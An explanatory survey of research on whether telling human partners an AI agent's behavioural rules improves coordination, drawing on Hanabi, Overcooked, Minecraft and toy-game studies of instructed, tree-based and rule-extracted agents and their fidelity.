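# Sharing an AI agent's behavioural rules with its human partners: does it improve coordination?

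## What does it mean for an agent to share its rules, and why would a partner need them?

Research on human–AI coordination studies how people and AI agents work together on a shared task. An agent here is an AI system that chooses its own actions. It plays cards, cooks soup or gathers building material with a person, and the two succeed or fail as a pair. Each partner's best next action depends on what the other is about to do. People who work together settle much of this by talking or by habit. An agent that has learned by trial and error also behaves in regular ways, but its partner cannot see those patterns because they are encoded in the weights of a neural network.

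A human partner can try to guess an agent's rules by watching it, but often has little time to do so. Sharing the rules means telling the partner in words how the agent behaves ("if you hint a colour, it plays that card"), either before or during the work. The term "sharing" is loose, since the partner usually gets the rules from a researcher, a developer or an on-screen display rather than from the agent itself.

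### A game with five balls

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a toy game called Say-Select. Five balls lie in front of two players, Alice and Bob. Some are worth +1 and the rest −1. Only Alice can see which are which, and her only move is to say a number from 1 to 5. Bob then either picks up a ball or quits, which ends the game. After each pick, the two share the reward, the ball goes back with a value of −1, and play continues.

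Most people would find the same solution. Bob takes the ball whose number Alice says, and he quits when she says the same number twice in a row. The repeat works as a stop signal because the ball he has just taken is now worth −1, so Alice has no other reason to name it again.

The scoring doesn't favour this solution, though. Suppose Bob always takes the next ball up, so he takes ball 2 when he hears 1, and ball 1 when he hears 5. If Alice knows this, she says 5 when she wants him to take ball 1, and the pair does exactly as well. There are 120 equally good ways to match five numbers to five balls one to one, not counting odder schemes in which Bob's choice depends on the last two numbers in combination.

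Suppose a person plays Alice, and Bob takes the ball one above the number she says. Balls 1 and 5 each earn a point. She says "1" and Bob takes ball 2, which loses a point. She assumes he made a mistake and says "1" again, and Bob quits, leaving the pair with −1. If someone had explained the scheme to her in one sentence beforehand, she would have said 5, then 4, then 4 again, which would have earned two points and then ended the game.

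Bob's *policy* is his complete mapping from what he observes to what he does. Hu and Sadigh write it as π(a | τ), the probability of each action a given τ, everything the agent has observed and done so far. Bob's action depends only on the last two numbers, so his policy fits in a table of 25 cells, each holding a ball or "quit".

A *convention* is one of several equally good ways of coordinating, and it works only if both partners follow it. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, take their definition from the philosopher David Lewis, who describes a convention as a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions and sustains itself because neither partner gains by dropping it alone.

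A *behavioural rule* is a general statement of what the agent does in a class of situations, such as "it takes the next ball up from the number it hears". This rule covers most of Bob's table but can get some cells wrong. Somebody also has to formulate it. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out that the learning agents they study do not encode conventions anywhere. The agents have a policy, and "conventions" are an abstraction that makes the policy easier for people to discuss.

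### Hanabi and Overcooked

Two larger games recur in the experiments. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards from a 50-card deck in five colours. Together they try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and players regain a token by discarding a card or finishing a stack. Three misplayed cards end the game with a score of 0.

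Bard and colleagues calculate that a group can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs by both colour and rank. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. Hu and Sadigh describe a common arrangement among experienced players: a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "keep this card". The reverse works equally well if both players use it.

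Scores from different Hanabi experiments are not always comparable, because some researchers let the pair keep its points after the third mistake and others do not. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) calls keeping the points "lenient" scoring. The choice makes a large difference to the scores of a pair that often makes three mistakes.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version of the video game Overcooked that researchers use. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, dish it up and deliver it for 20 points, repeating this as often as they can before time runs out. Both can see the whole kitchen, but they have to coordinate who does which job and who gets out of whose way. One of the five layouts is so cramped that the cooks keep colliding, and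 another divides the kitchen so that neither can serve a soup alone. The paper describes a typical failure in which the agent plans for the person to turn round and fetch an onion, but the person goes for a plate instead, and both end up going for the same soup.

### Why self-play produces strange conventions

Developers often train agents by self-play, that is, with copies of themselves as partners, a method that produced superhuman players of chess and Go. Never having met a person does the agent little harm in those games, because an opponent's mistake only helps it. In a cooperative task, a partner's mistake can hurt them both, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the agent expects 8, but its partner's mistake leaves them both with 1.

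Mistakes are only part of it, since two flawless players can also fail together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the reason in symbols. Write J(π¹, π²) for the score that two policies can expect together. Self-play looks for the pair that makes J as large as possible. Let φ be a relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi. If both policies undergo the swap, the score stays where it was:

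J(φ(π¹), φ(π²)) = J(π¹, π²)

If only one partner switches to a different labelling, the score can collapse. Self-play trains both partners together, so this mismatch never arises and nothing in the training favours one labelling over another. Which one the pair learns depends on chance. Hu and Sadigh ran ordinary self-play on Say-Select with different random seeds and got different tables for Bob, all of them optimal with the Alice from the same run but unintuitive to anyone else.

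Hu and colleagues also give a simpler example, in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn something only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Sensible strangers would both pull the tenth, because it is the odd one out. Agents trained by self-play instead settle on one of the nine levers that pay more, so agents from separate training runs match about one time in nine.

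Hu and colleagues trained a set of Hanabi agents with one leading method, varying the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner from their own training run and 2.52 with agents from other runs. In one mismatched pair, the first agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it as "play your second card". *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent for which a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant "play your newest card". When two copies of this agent played together, roughly 40% of the information that passed between them came from such conventions rather than from the literal content of the hints and the card counts.

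People can also rely on conventions when they play together. Fukushima and Puphal studied public records of Hanabi games from an online community that teaches its members a system of conventions. For every card played, they computed the probability of a mistake from literal information alone and compared it with how often mistakes happened. The human players made mistakes 26 percentage points less often than the literal prediction. The difference was about 22 points for the most convention-dependent agents in the comparison and less than 2 for agents trained to read past moves only literally. Much of the human excess came from hints that point to a card other than the one they touch, which none of the agents had learned to use. The figure does not describe people in general, because these games took place within a trained community, but a newcomer to those games would also want the rules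 explained.

Stating a rule can add more when the convention is harder to guess. Bard and colleagues observe that complete beginners at Hanabi hint at playable cards in their first game, and play cards on partial information because they work out why their partner gave the hint. An agent whose conventions match that kind of reasoning has little to explain, but a partner would need to be told a convention like "yellow means newest card" because nobody would work it out that way.

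### Rules, status messages and reasons after the event

A *status message*, such as "picking up ball 2" in Say-Select, describes what the agent is doing now, not what it would do in other situations. A reason given after the event adds an explanation, as in "it took ball 2 because you said 1". Neither is a rule, though both are easy to mistake for one. Of the 120 one-to-one schemes, 24 send the number 1 to ball 2, and Alice still cannot tell which of them the agent is using. The rule "it takes the next ball up" leaves only one. A reason given after the event can also be plausible without matching what produced the action.

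*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) compares the two kinds of statement. Participants worked on a house in the building game Minecraft with an agent that collected and crafted materials. The agent followed *decision-tree policies*, branching series of yes/no tests that end in an action. In one condition, the screen showed a status message, a short phrase for the action at the end of the current branch. In another, it showed the whole tree with the current branch highlighted, so participants could also see what the agent would do if the tests came out differently. This second display gave participants a full set of behavioural rules, but also more to read while they were building.

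### Where the rules come from

Some rules are written before the agent is trained. Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction in plain English, roughly "if your partner names the colour of some of your cards, play those cards", and used a language model to steer the agent's training towards it. The human partner can then read the same instruction. But training also rewards the agent for scoring points, so the agent may not always follow the instruction, and somebody has to check how closely it does.

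Other rules are extracted from an agent after it has learned. Researchers found the "red or yellow" convention this way, by reading through records of games. They report that the partner then played its newest card in over 80% of cases. A rule's *fidelity* is the share of situations in which it matches what the agent does, and here a person who trusted the rule completely could be wrong up to one time in five. The researchers also say that not all of the agent's play was easy to follow. Extracting rules this way favours regularities that are easy to put into words.

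Paleja and colleagues took neither route. They designed the agent's trees by hand, as a stand-in for the readable models that machine learning can produce, and tuned them in a pilot study with 30 people. Fidelity is perfect because the agent runs on the same rules that participants see, so the experiment is a clean test of whether people can use a true rule. It leaves open whether a learned agent would yield rules that are both true and short enough to read.

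An agent's policy can be readable without being shared, because someone still has to show it to the partner. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents an Overcooked agent whose learned policy is itself a readable tree, so its rules don't need to be extracted separately. The paper's trial with human partners compared versions of the agent by average reward.

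### What can improve

Sharing an agent's rules might improve three things. The first is whether people can predict the agent's next action using their *mental model*, which is their working picture of what the agent does and why. The second is team performance, measured in points, soups made or minutes taken. The third is whether people like and trust the agent, which researchers measure with questionnaires. The natural baseline for all three is *observation alone*, where people see the agent act but nobody tells them its rules.

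The evidence does not support the idea that better prediction leads to better teamwork and then to trust. In the first of Paleja and colleagues' two studies, people who saw the agent's decision tree predicted its behaviour better than people with no explanation. In the second, skilled Minecraft players took longer to finish the house with explanations on the screen, yet participants as a whole rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate.

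*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly mixed results from a simulated surveillance mission with 60 participants. Those who read documentation about the agent adopted sophisticated team strategies fastest, but they played so cautiously that they missed out on high scores.

People can also prefer one agent to another without scoring better with it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play with a learned agent and with one that followed hand-coded rules, without telling them which was which. Scores did not differ significantly, but participants clearly preferred the rule-based agent. With 29 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in score, and an agent that follows rules does not necessarily share them with its partner. People also don't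 always prefer rule-based agents. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), which describes a larger experiment with 241 people, reports that some learned Hanabi agents earned higher teamwork ratings than rule-based ones and were also among the best on objective measures.

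## How can an agent's behaviour be turned into rules a person can read?

A developer can write an agent's rules before training and push the agent towards them during training, or build the agent so that its policy is a short series of tests. If the agent has already been trained, the developer has to derive the rules from records of what it does.

### Writing the rule before training

instructRL, the method of Hu and Sadigh, starts with the written instruction to play any cards whose colour the partner names. A second part adds that if the partner does anything else, the agent may hint a colour in return. Swapping "colour" and "rank" gives the opposite convention.

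A language model, GPT-3.5, then checks every possible move against the instruction. A small program describes the partner's last action in a sentence, and the model answers a yes/no question about each move, such as whether the agent should now play the card in position E. A yes scores 1 and a no scores 0. A standard formula, the softmax, converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, written p(a | τ) for move a after the history τ.

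The language model knows very little about the game. It gets neither the rules of Hanabi nor the partner's hand, only the partner's last action. The skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays a huge number of games and learns from the points. On each turn it picks the move that maximises

Q(τ, a) + λ log p(a | τ)

Q(τ, a) is the agent's estimate of how many more points the pair will earn if the agent makes move a. The logarithm of p is always negative, but closer to zero for moves that fit the instruction. The weight λ sets how much the instruction counts relative to points. After each move, the agent adjusts Q towards the points it has just received plus its (slightly discounted) estimate for the next move, which it picks by the same formula. The reward for following the instruction is not included in Q, so Q remains an estimate of points.

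Suppose the partner has pointed out that card E is red, and the agent has 18 legal moves. The language model answers yes to playing E and no to the other 17. The softmax gives playing E a probability of e/(e + 17), or about 0.138, and every other move 1/(e + 17), or about 0.051. The logarithms are −1.98 and −2.98. With Hu and Sadigh's starting value of λ = 0.15, playing E loses 0.30 points and every other move loses 0.45, so the instruction favours playing E by 0.15 points.

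If the agent expects 15.0 more points from playing E and 15.1 from hinting a rank, the totals are 14.70 and 14.65, so it plays E. Without the instruction, it would have given the hint. But if earlier hints had shown that E is a red 5 while the red stack had only reached 1, playing E would use up one of the three mistakes. The expected points from playing it would probably fall by far more than 0.15, and the agent would break the rule.

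The head start also shrinks, because Hu and Sadigh halve λ every 50,000 training batches, which takes it below 0.01 in the last fifth of training. Such a small nudge can settle the convention because colour and rank hints work equally well at first. Once both copies of the agent lean towards colour hints for playable cards, playing a card after a colour hint earns more points, so training reinforces the habit. The nudge has to come during training, though. When Hu and Sadigh added the language-model term to an agent that had already finished ordinary training, the agent played worse with copies of itself, and its score with a colour-instructed partner rose only from 21.86 to 22.04.

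The instructions led agents to conventions that a person can state in two sentences, and the instructed agents scored about as well as uninstructed ones. In self-play, agents with the colour instruction averaged 23.78 points out of 25 and agents with the rank instruction 23.92, against 23.96 for uninstructed agents (λ set to 0). Pairs from different training runs also scored about 23.8, with or without an instruction. Hu and colleagues had previously seen scores fall to 2.52 in such pairings. The instructions don't explain the difference, since all of Hu and Sadigh's agents started from the same ready-made player, which plays a card only when it knows the card is safe and mixes colour and rank hints evenly.

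### Checking whether the rule is true

Since an instructed agent can break its rule, a partner needs to know how often it does. Fidelity measures this. Take n recorded situations in which the rule applies. Write r(τᵢ) for the action that the rule predicts in situation i, and aᵢ for what the agent did:

fidelity = (number of situations in which r(τᵢ) = aᵢ) / n

The five-ball game shows how the calculation works. Hu and Sadigh trained Bob with the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner". In all ten training runs he learned to take the ball Alice names and to quit when she repeats a number. Quitting isn't part of the instruction, and Bob learned it from the points. The instruction correctly predicts 20 of the 25 cells in his table and is wrong for the five in which Alice has said the same number twice, so its fidelity is 80%.

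Counting turns in actual games gives a different figure. If two balls are worth a point, Alice names one, then the other, then repeats herself. The instruction predicts two of Bob's three actions, or 67%. If all five balls are worth a point, it predicts five out of six, or 83%. Fidelity therefore depends on which situations are counted, and they should be the ones the partner will meet. This is a problem for fidelity measured in self-play, because a copy of the agent gives only the hints that suit its own convention, and a person will give others.

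Counting errors also gives every error the same weight. Here the short rule fails in only one kind of situation, but that situation ends the game. If Alice knows only this rule, she can collect every point but won't know how to stop.

A rule can also have high fidelity while covering little of the agent's behaviour. For example, "If you hint a colour, I play that card" doesn't predict what the agent discards. A useful report would give both the rule's fidelity and the share of turns it applies to.

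Hu and Sadigh checked their Hanabi agents over 1,000 games of self-play by counting which actions followed which hints and looking at what the agents knew about each card they played. Instructed agents relied much more on the type of hint named in their instruction. This is good evidence that the instruction influenced their play, but neither check shows how often agents played the hinted card after a colour hint. The counts also showed that all the agents concentrated on hinting at and playing the newest card, a habit the instruction doesn't mention.

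Hu and Sadigh report that the language model's answers matched a rule-based answer key on all 3,852 questions. This 100% figure shows that the model read the instruction correctly, but it doesn't measure how closely the agent follows the instruction, because the agent can overrule the model. The agent also doesn't depend much on the model's accuracy. A simpler wording of the instruction led the model to make mistakes on about 3% of the questions but produced almost the same agents. Scores between agents dropped noticeably only when more than 10–15% of the answers used in training had random errors.

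### Training an agent that is already a tree

The Minecraft agent used hand-designed trees. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained Overcooked agents whose policies are decision trees from the start.

The difficulty is that reinforcement learning improves a policy through many tiny adjustments, and a yes/no test can't change by a tiny amount. The solution is to give each test a soft version:

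y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is a list of facts about the kitchen, such as whether the agent is holding an onion. The weights w set how much each fact counts, b is a threshold and α sets how sharply the result switches. The output y lies between 0 and 1, so training can adjust it slightly up or down. When the agent acts, it uses a hard version of this test, which checks one fact and gives a yes or no. Training adjusts the weights as though the agent had used the soft version. The agent therefore plays using the same tree that is printed, so nothing is lost in conversion.

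Small trees are hard to train, because a small tree may have no branch that happens to start near a good policy. Paleja and colleagues therefore trained large trees and then pruned them. Their algorithm removes branches that the agent can never reach. If the first test is whether the agent is holding an onion, and a later test on the "no" side repeats it, the agent can never reach the later test's "yes" branch. The "yes" branch of a test for more than three onions in a pot is also unreachable, because a pot holds only three. Removing these branches doesn't change the agent's behaviour. In the two kitchens of the experiment, the pruned trees had two and three leaves. A person can read a two-leaf tree as one sentence of the form "if X, the agent does A; otherwise, it does B".

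A person who knows the tree still can't always predict the agent's next action, because each leaf holds a set of probabilities. If a leaf sends the agent for an onion 70% of the time and for a plate 30% of the time, a person who always predicts the onion will be wrong 30% of the time. Training included a penalty that pushed each leaf to concentrate its probability on fewer actions. Paleja and colleagues thought that trees with one fixed action per leaf might be easier to understand, but those trees never reached a similar level of play.

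The actions in the leaves are also whole tasks, such as "get an onion", and a separate route planner moves the agent around the kitchen. This keeps the tree small, but the tree doesn't show which route the agent will take, and that matters to a partner in a narrow corridor.

The trees scored well below neural networks. With the simulated partners from their own training, the trees averaged 315 points in one kitchen and 171 in the other, while the networks averaged 403 and 295. Part of the gap may come from the training, since each tree learned alongside a single partner and the networks learned with a varied population. Readable rules can score well, but the training didn't find such rules. In the second kitchen, a pair of agents following a cooperative strategy that the researchers had programmed by hand scored 408.

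### Having a language model write the tree

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* avoids the training problem by having a language model, GPT-4o, write the tree. The method, called Co-π-tree, produces two connected trees. The first predicts what the partner is about to do. The second picks the agent's action and can use that prediction:

ẑ = T_pred(x), then a = T_act(x, ẑ)

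where x describes the kitchen and recent actions, ẑ is the predicted errand of the partner and a is the agent's own errand. If the first tree predicts that the partner will deliver the finished soup, the second can send the agent for onions.

The language model receives the rules of the game, the legal actions and a few worked scenes. It drafts both trees and translates them into ordinary program code. The agent then plays with a simulated partner. The new trees replace the old ones only if the score at least equals the best so far. The language model then reads a log of the game, picks the branch that seems most harmful and proposes a repair for the next draft. After ten rounds the trees are final, and the agent plays without consulting the language model again.

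In one example, the first draft always predicted that an empty-handed partner would fetch an onion. The repaired branch predicts that the partner will fetch a plate when a soup is ready and no pot needs onions. This and two other repairs raised the average score in that kitchen from 160.0 to 186.7. With simulated partners, the final trees had the highest average reward in 8 of 10 combinations of kitchen and starting position, ahead of several kinds of neural-network agent. However, they start with a great deal of human knowledge about the game, which Paleja and colleagues' trees had to learn from the points they scored.

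A person would read about twenty if–then rules. The prediction tree could be the more useful half, because it shows how the agent interprets its partner's behaviour. For example, a partner holding a plate can see that the agent now expects them to fill it with soup.

The printed rules aren't completely reliable, though. One repaired branch sends an agent that is already holding a plate to pick up an onion, which the game doesn't allow because a cook can hold only one thing. The agent's actual move must then depend on the code around the tree, which checks whether actions are possible. Several rules for an empty-handed agent also overlap, so a reader has to know which one takes priority. Even when an agent runs on the tree, the printed version needs to be checked against the code if the two can differ.

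### Turning failures into general laws

Some rules are much more general. *LLawCo* (Zhou, Gan and Cherian, 2026) studies pairs of language-model agents that carry out household tasks in a simulator and can message each other. For each game a pair failed, the language model writes a short reason. In one failed game, an agent kept asking its partner to put things on the table but never picked anything up itself. The model then condenses all the reasons into at most five "laws", each with a short description and a name such as "Plan Before Acting" or "Avoid Infinite Loops".

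These laws begin as advice to the agent. To train the agent to follow them routinely, the researchers take successful games that fit the laws and have the language model justify each action by citing one law. They then train the model further on these justifications and actions. On a new task, the agent has the laws in its instructions and writes a thought citing one of them before it acts. A human partner could therefore read the laws beforehand and the agent's thoughts during the task.

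The laws influence behaviour. In a test with 100 queries, the model chose to send its partner a message 55% of the time without any laws and 92% of the time with them. When Zhou and colleagues replaced "Begin with a Plan" with "Prioritize Immediate Action", the figure fell to 19%. These changes are stronger evidence than the commentary alone, because the training justifications were written after the fact by a language model that was told the action "has already been chosen" and asked to supply a thought. An agent trained on such examples could learn to cite a suitable law for whatever it was going to do anyway.

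The laws vary widely in how well they predict the agent's actions. The agent sent a message 91.3% of the time when it cited "Use Clear and Effective Communication", while its most common action when it cited "Plan Before Acting" was walking somewhere, which it did only 48.5% of the time. A law like the second is hard to score for fidelity, since almost any action is compatible with having planned. The laws also don't identify a single policy. Three complete runs of the method produced three differently worded sets, yet agents from different runs chose the same first action in 86–88% of cases.

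### Reading the rules off finished runs

None of these methods helps someone who has a trained agent but can't retrain it. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) deals with teams of such agents, each of which acts on its own limited view. Its method needs only a record of which agent completed which task, and in what order.

Suppose agent 1 puts out fire A, clears rubble B and then rescues victim C. Agent 2 helps with A and C, and agent 3 puts out fire D alone. The algorithm makes one node per task and labels it with the agents involved. It draws an arrow from each task to the next one on the same agent's list. Agent 1's list gives A→B and B→C, and agent 2's gives A→C. The algorithm deletes A→C because the other two arrows already put A before C. The result is a Hasse diagram, a drawing of which tasks come before which. D has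 no arrow connecting it to the other tasks, so its place in the order is unknown.

The method turns these diagrams into sentences. One explanation would be that A and B must be complete before agents 1 and 2 rescue C, and that D *may* need to be too. People in the study saw a table of which agents do which tasks, a list of ordering rules, and the three most frequent plans from 100 runs, with the likelihood of each.

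Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct, meaning that every path through it respects the order in which each agent worked, and complete, meaning that every agent's full list appears along some path. But the proof covers only one run. In a search-and-rescue task with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. A diagram can therefore be a poor guide to the next run even if it records one run perfectly, and "must" means only that the recorded runs went that way. To measure the rules' fidelity, someone would have to extract them from some runs and test them on others.

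### Short rules and accurate rules

Cutting dead branches from a tree or redundant arrows from a diagram shortens a rule without changing any of its predictions. Shortening it further means treating some situations as the same even though the agent behaves differently in them. For example, "Bob takes the ball you name" is wrong at the end of every game. Adding "and quits if you repeat a number" corrects the rule but makes it seven words longer. In Hanabi, the exceptions depend on the stacks, the discards and all the earlier hints, so a list of them would soon be too long to use during a game.

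Hedging can hide the errors without fixing them. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, Boggess and colleagues' explanations of when a task happens contained no "must" conditions and 153 "may" conditions. Such an explanation is hardly ever wrong, but nobody could use it to plan. Vague wording has the same effect in a law like "Plan Before Acting".

Comparisons of length can also mislead when methods cover different numbers of runs. In the search-and-rescue task, Boggess and colleagues' diagrams had 8 nodes on average, compared with 534 for an older method, but each diagram covered a single run while the older method's graphs covered all 100.

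The other approach is to change the agent until a short rule describes its behaviour. The resulting loss in performance varies widely. The Hanabi instructions lowered scores by 0.04 to 0.18 points out of 25, while Paleja and colleagues' trees fell 22% and 42% short of the neural networks, though the trees and networks were also trained differently. A likely reason for the smaller loss in Hanabi is that the game has many equally good conventions, so choosing one that is easy to describe sacrifices very little. An instruction also leaves the agent free to choose any move when points are at stake, whereas a small tree restricts every move.

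More rules don't necessarily produce a better agent. With Qwen-3-14B, a mid-sized language model, Zhou and colleagues' agents completed 68% of tasks with three rules, 74% with five and 67% with ten. These figures measure the agents' success, not how many rules a person could use.

That distinction applies to all of these methods. An agent plays the same whether or not its partner has read its rules, so a good score shows that the rules make a good policy but not whether they help a partner. Only some of the researchers showed people their rules.

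| Work | What a person would read | Did people see the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Sadigh | A two-sentence instruction | Yes, before playing with the agent |
| Paleja and colleagues | A tree, initially with two or three leaves | Yes, between rounds of play, and some people could edit it |
| *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* | About twenty if–then rules | The paper reports no such test; 20 volunteers played with the agents, and the researchers measured reward |
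| Zhou and colleagues | Up to five general laws | No, the experiments involved only agents |
| Boggess and colleagues | Task assignments, ordering rules and likely plans | Yes, but people answered questions about the agents and didn't work with them |

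## How well do people coordinate with an agent by watching it?

In the five-ball game, suppose Alice knows that Bob takes a different ball for each number, but not which ball goes with which number. Trying one number cuts the 120 possible mappings (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) to 24, trying a second leaves 6, and trying a third leaves 2. After a fourth, Alice knows the whole mapping, because only one ball remains for the last number.

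Alice can lose points while gathering those examples. In the earlier game, balls 1 and 5 were worth a point each and Bob took the next ball up. If Alice tries 1, 2, 3 and 4, Bob picks up three bad balls and then ball 5, which puts the pair on −2. She now knows to say 5 for ball 1, and they finish on −1. If she had been told the rule beforehand, they would have finished on 2. She loses those three points only once, though, which averages 0.03 points a game over a hundred games with the same Bob. Telling her the rule therefore matters much more if they will play only a few times.

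She may also need fewer than four examples. Once Bob has taken ball 2 for "1" and ball 3 for "2", most people would guess "next ball up", although five other mappings still fit. If he had taken ball 4 and then ball 1, she would see no obvious pattern and would have to keep trying numbers.

Rare behaviour takes longer to discover. If a branch of the agent's rule applies on a share p of turns, and turns are independent of each other, the chance of watching n turns without seeing it is

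(1 − p)ⁿ

A person who watches an agent for 20 turns has a 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% chance of never seeing a branch that applies on 5% of turns. They would need to watch 59 turns to bring that chance below 5%, or about 300 if the branch applies on only 1% of turns. In real games, the chance of missing a branch can be higher than this formula gives, because rare situations tend to cluster. For example, someone who watches only the opening will never see a rule for the last few turns applied. Even a person who sees the rare move may not realise what triggered it.

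In some games, a person can learn about a convention only by getting it wrong. A Hanabi player who misreads a hint loses one of the pair's three lives, so the pair can learn from only two such mistakes in each game before a third ends it.

Stated rules should therefore help most where the agent's behaviour is arbitrary, rare or risky to learn through mistakes, and help little where people would have guessed it anyway. The size of the benefit also depends on how long the experimenter lets the comparison group watch the agent.

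### Two Hanabi partners, neither of them explained

Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues had to learn how each agent behaved from play alone. After one practice game, they played three games with the rule-based agent, SmartBot, and three with the learned one, Other-Play. The researchers varied which agent came first.

Scores did not differ significantly between agents, but they were significantly higher in the second set of three games than in the first (p = 0.009). Siu and colleagues interpret this as people adapting their play over time. But people played the second set with a different agent, so the improvement can't come from having learned a particular partner's habits. More likely, they were getting better at Hanabi, at using the interface or at playing with computer partners in general. Scores also rose from game to game within each set, which could reflect familiarity with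 one agent. That trend narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061), though three games is little time to learn a partner's conventions.

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced at Hanabi rated SmartBot about the same as the 10 novices did, but they gave Other-Play, the learned agent, much lower marks for teamwork, comfort and how well they understood its intentions. After the agent had failed to act on several hints, one player remarked, "At this point, I don't know what the point is". Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which stops working with an unfamiliar kind of partner. They also point out that experience correlated significantly with score only in the SmartBot games, but this is weak support because the two correlations were similar, at 0.25 and 0.19.

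People can score very well with a partner they find baffling. Three participants reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with Other-Play. Over three games, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Yet all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

That preference isn't evidence for sharing rules, because participants never read SmartBot's rules. They may have preferred SmartBot because its hints were closer to the way they play. Siu and colleagues mention that some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card". A human partner could hardly work out this arbitrary convention without watching for a long time, but it can be explained in one short sentence.

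Siu and colleagues note that human players commonly agree on conventions before a game and discuss afterwards what went wrong. A participant who hasn't been told the agent's rules can do neither with an agent that can't talk.

Published scores that Siu and colleagues collected suggest that an agent can score much lower with people than with a copy of itself. One learned agent averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself and 9.2 with people. Other-Play, whose training was meant to prevent this drop, averaged 24.1 with itself and 15.8 with people. An older rule-based agent, Intentional, did better with people (15.0) than with itself (12.6). The experiments used different decks, players and procedures, so the exact differences don't mean much.

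### What people read into a hint

A final score mixes together everything that both partners did. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, look only at the cards people play. Like Fukushima and Puphal, they compare actual mistakes with the rate to expect from the literal hints and visible cards alone. If p̂ is the expected probability that a card fails, and y is 1 for a card that did fail and 0 for one that didn't, the measure over N plays is

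convention gap = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

In one of their examples, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Excluding the copies that the player can see elsewhere, the card could be any of eight, three of which would fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If people play such cards and fail much less often than that, something beyond the literal hints is helping them.

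The games with AI partners came from an older public collection of 2,040 games played by 228 people. For each game, the software randomly picked one of three rule-based agents as the partner. Outer plays only cards that are certain to be safe, and its hints give the person information they lack. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

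| Who played the cards | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a human partner | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with an AI partner, all games | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| AI agents with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

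(Rounding puts some of the gaps 0.1 away from the difference between the two percentages.)

The human pairs come from a community that publishes its conventions, so their +26.2 is closer to what partners achieve when they already share a written code than to what they achieve without one. The pairs also differ from the people in the AI games in skill and platform, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole ten-point difference to the partner.

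Comparing the three agents is fairer, because all the players came from the same collection and some met more than one agent. Among those who did, the gap was 16 to 20 points higher with Full or Intentional than with Outer. The result also doesn't depend on a few very active players. Two participants made 53% of the human plays, but counting every participant equally lowers the overall figure for AI partners only from 16.4 to 14.6.

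Going only by the literal information people had, the cards they played had about the same average chance of failing with all three agents (38–41%). But when people played a card on their next move after a hint, it failed about 8% of the time with Full and Intentional and 31% of the time with Outer. So people seem to have acted on Outer's hints much as they did on the other agents' hints, even though Outer's were a worse guide to what to play. The typical participant played only two games, which left little time to notice the difference. A one-sentence warning that Outer's hints often just fill in missing information might have prevented some of these failures, but we can't tell from these games.

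Experienced human pairs sometimes play a card that no hint has pointed to, because of what a hint left out or when it came. In the human pairs, these plays failed 22% of the time, far below the literal prediction of 69%. With AI partners, these plays failed 84% of the time, worse than the literal prediction of 72%. People may have been reading signals into the agents' hints that weren't there. But these plays made up only about 5% of the total, and according to the paper, doing worse than predicted doesn't by itself prove that anyone misread a signal.

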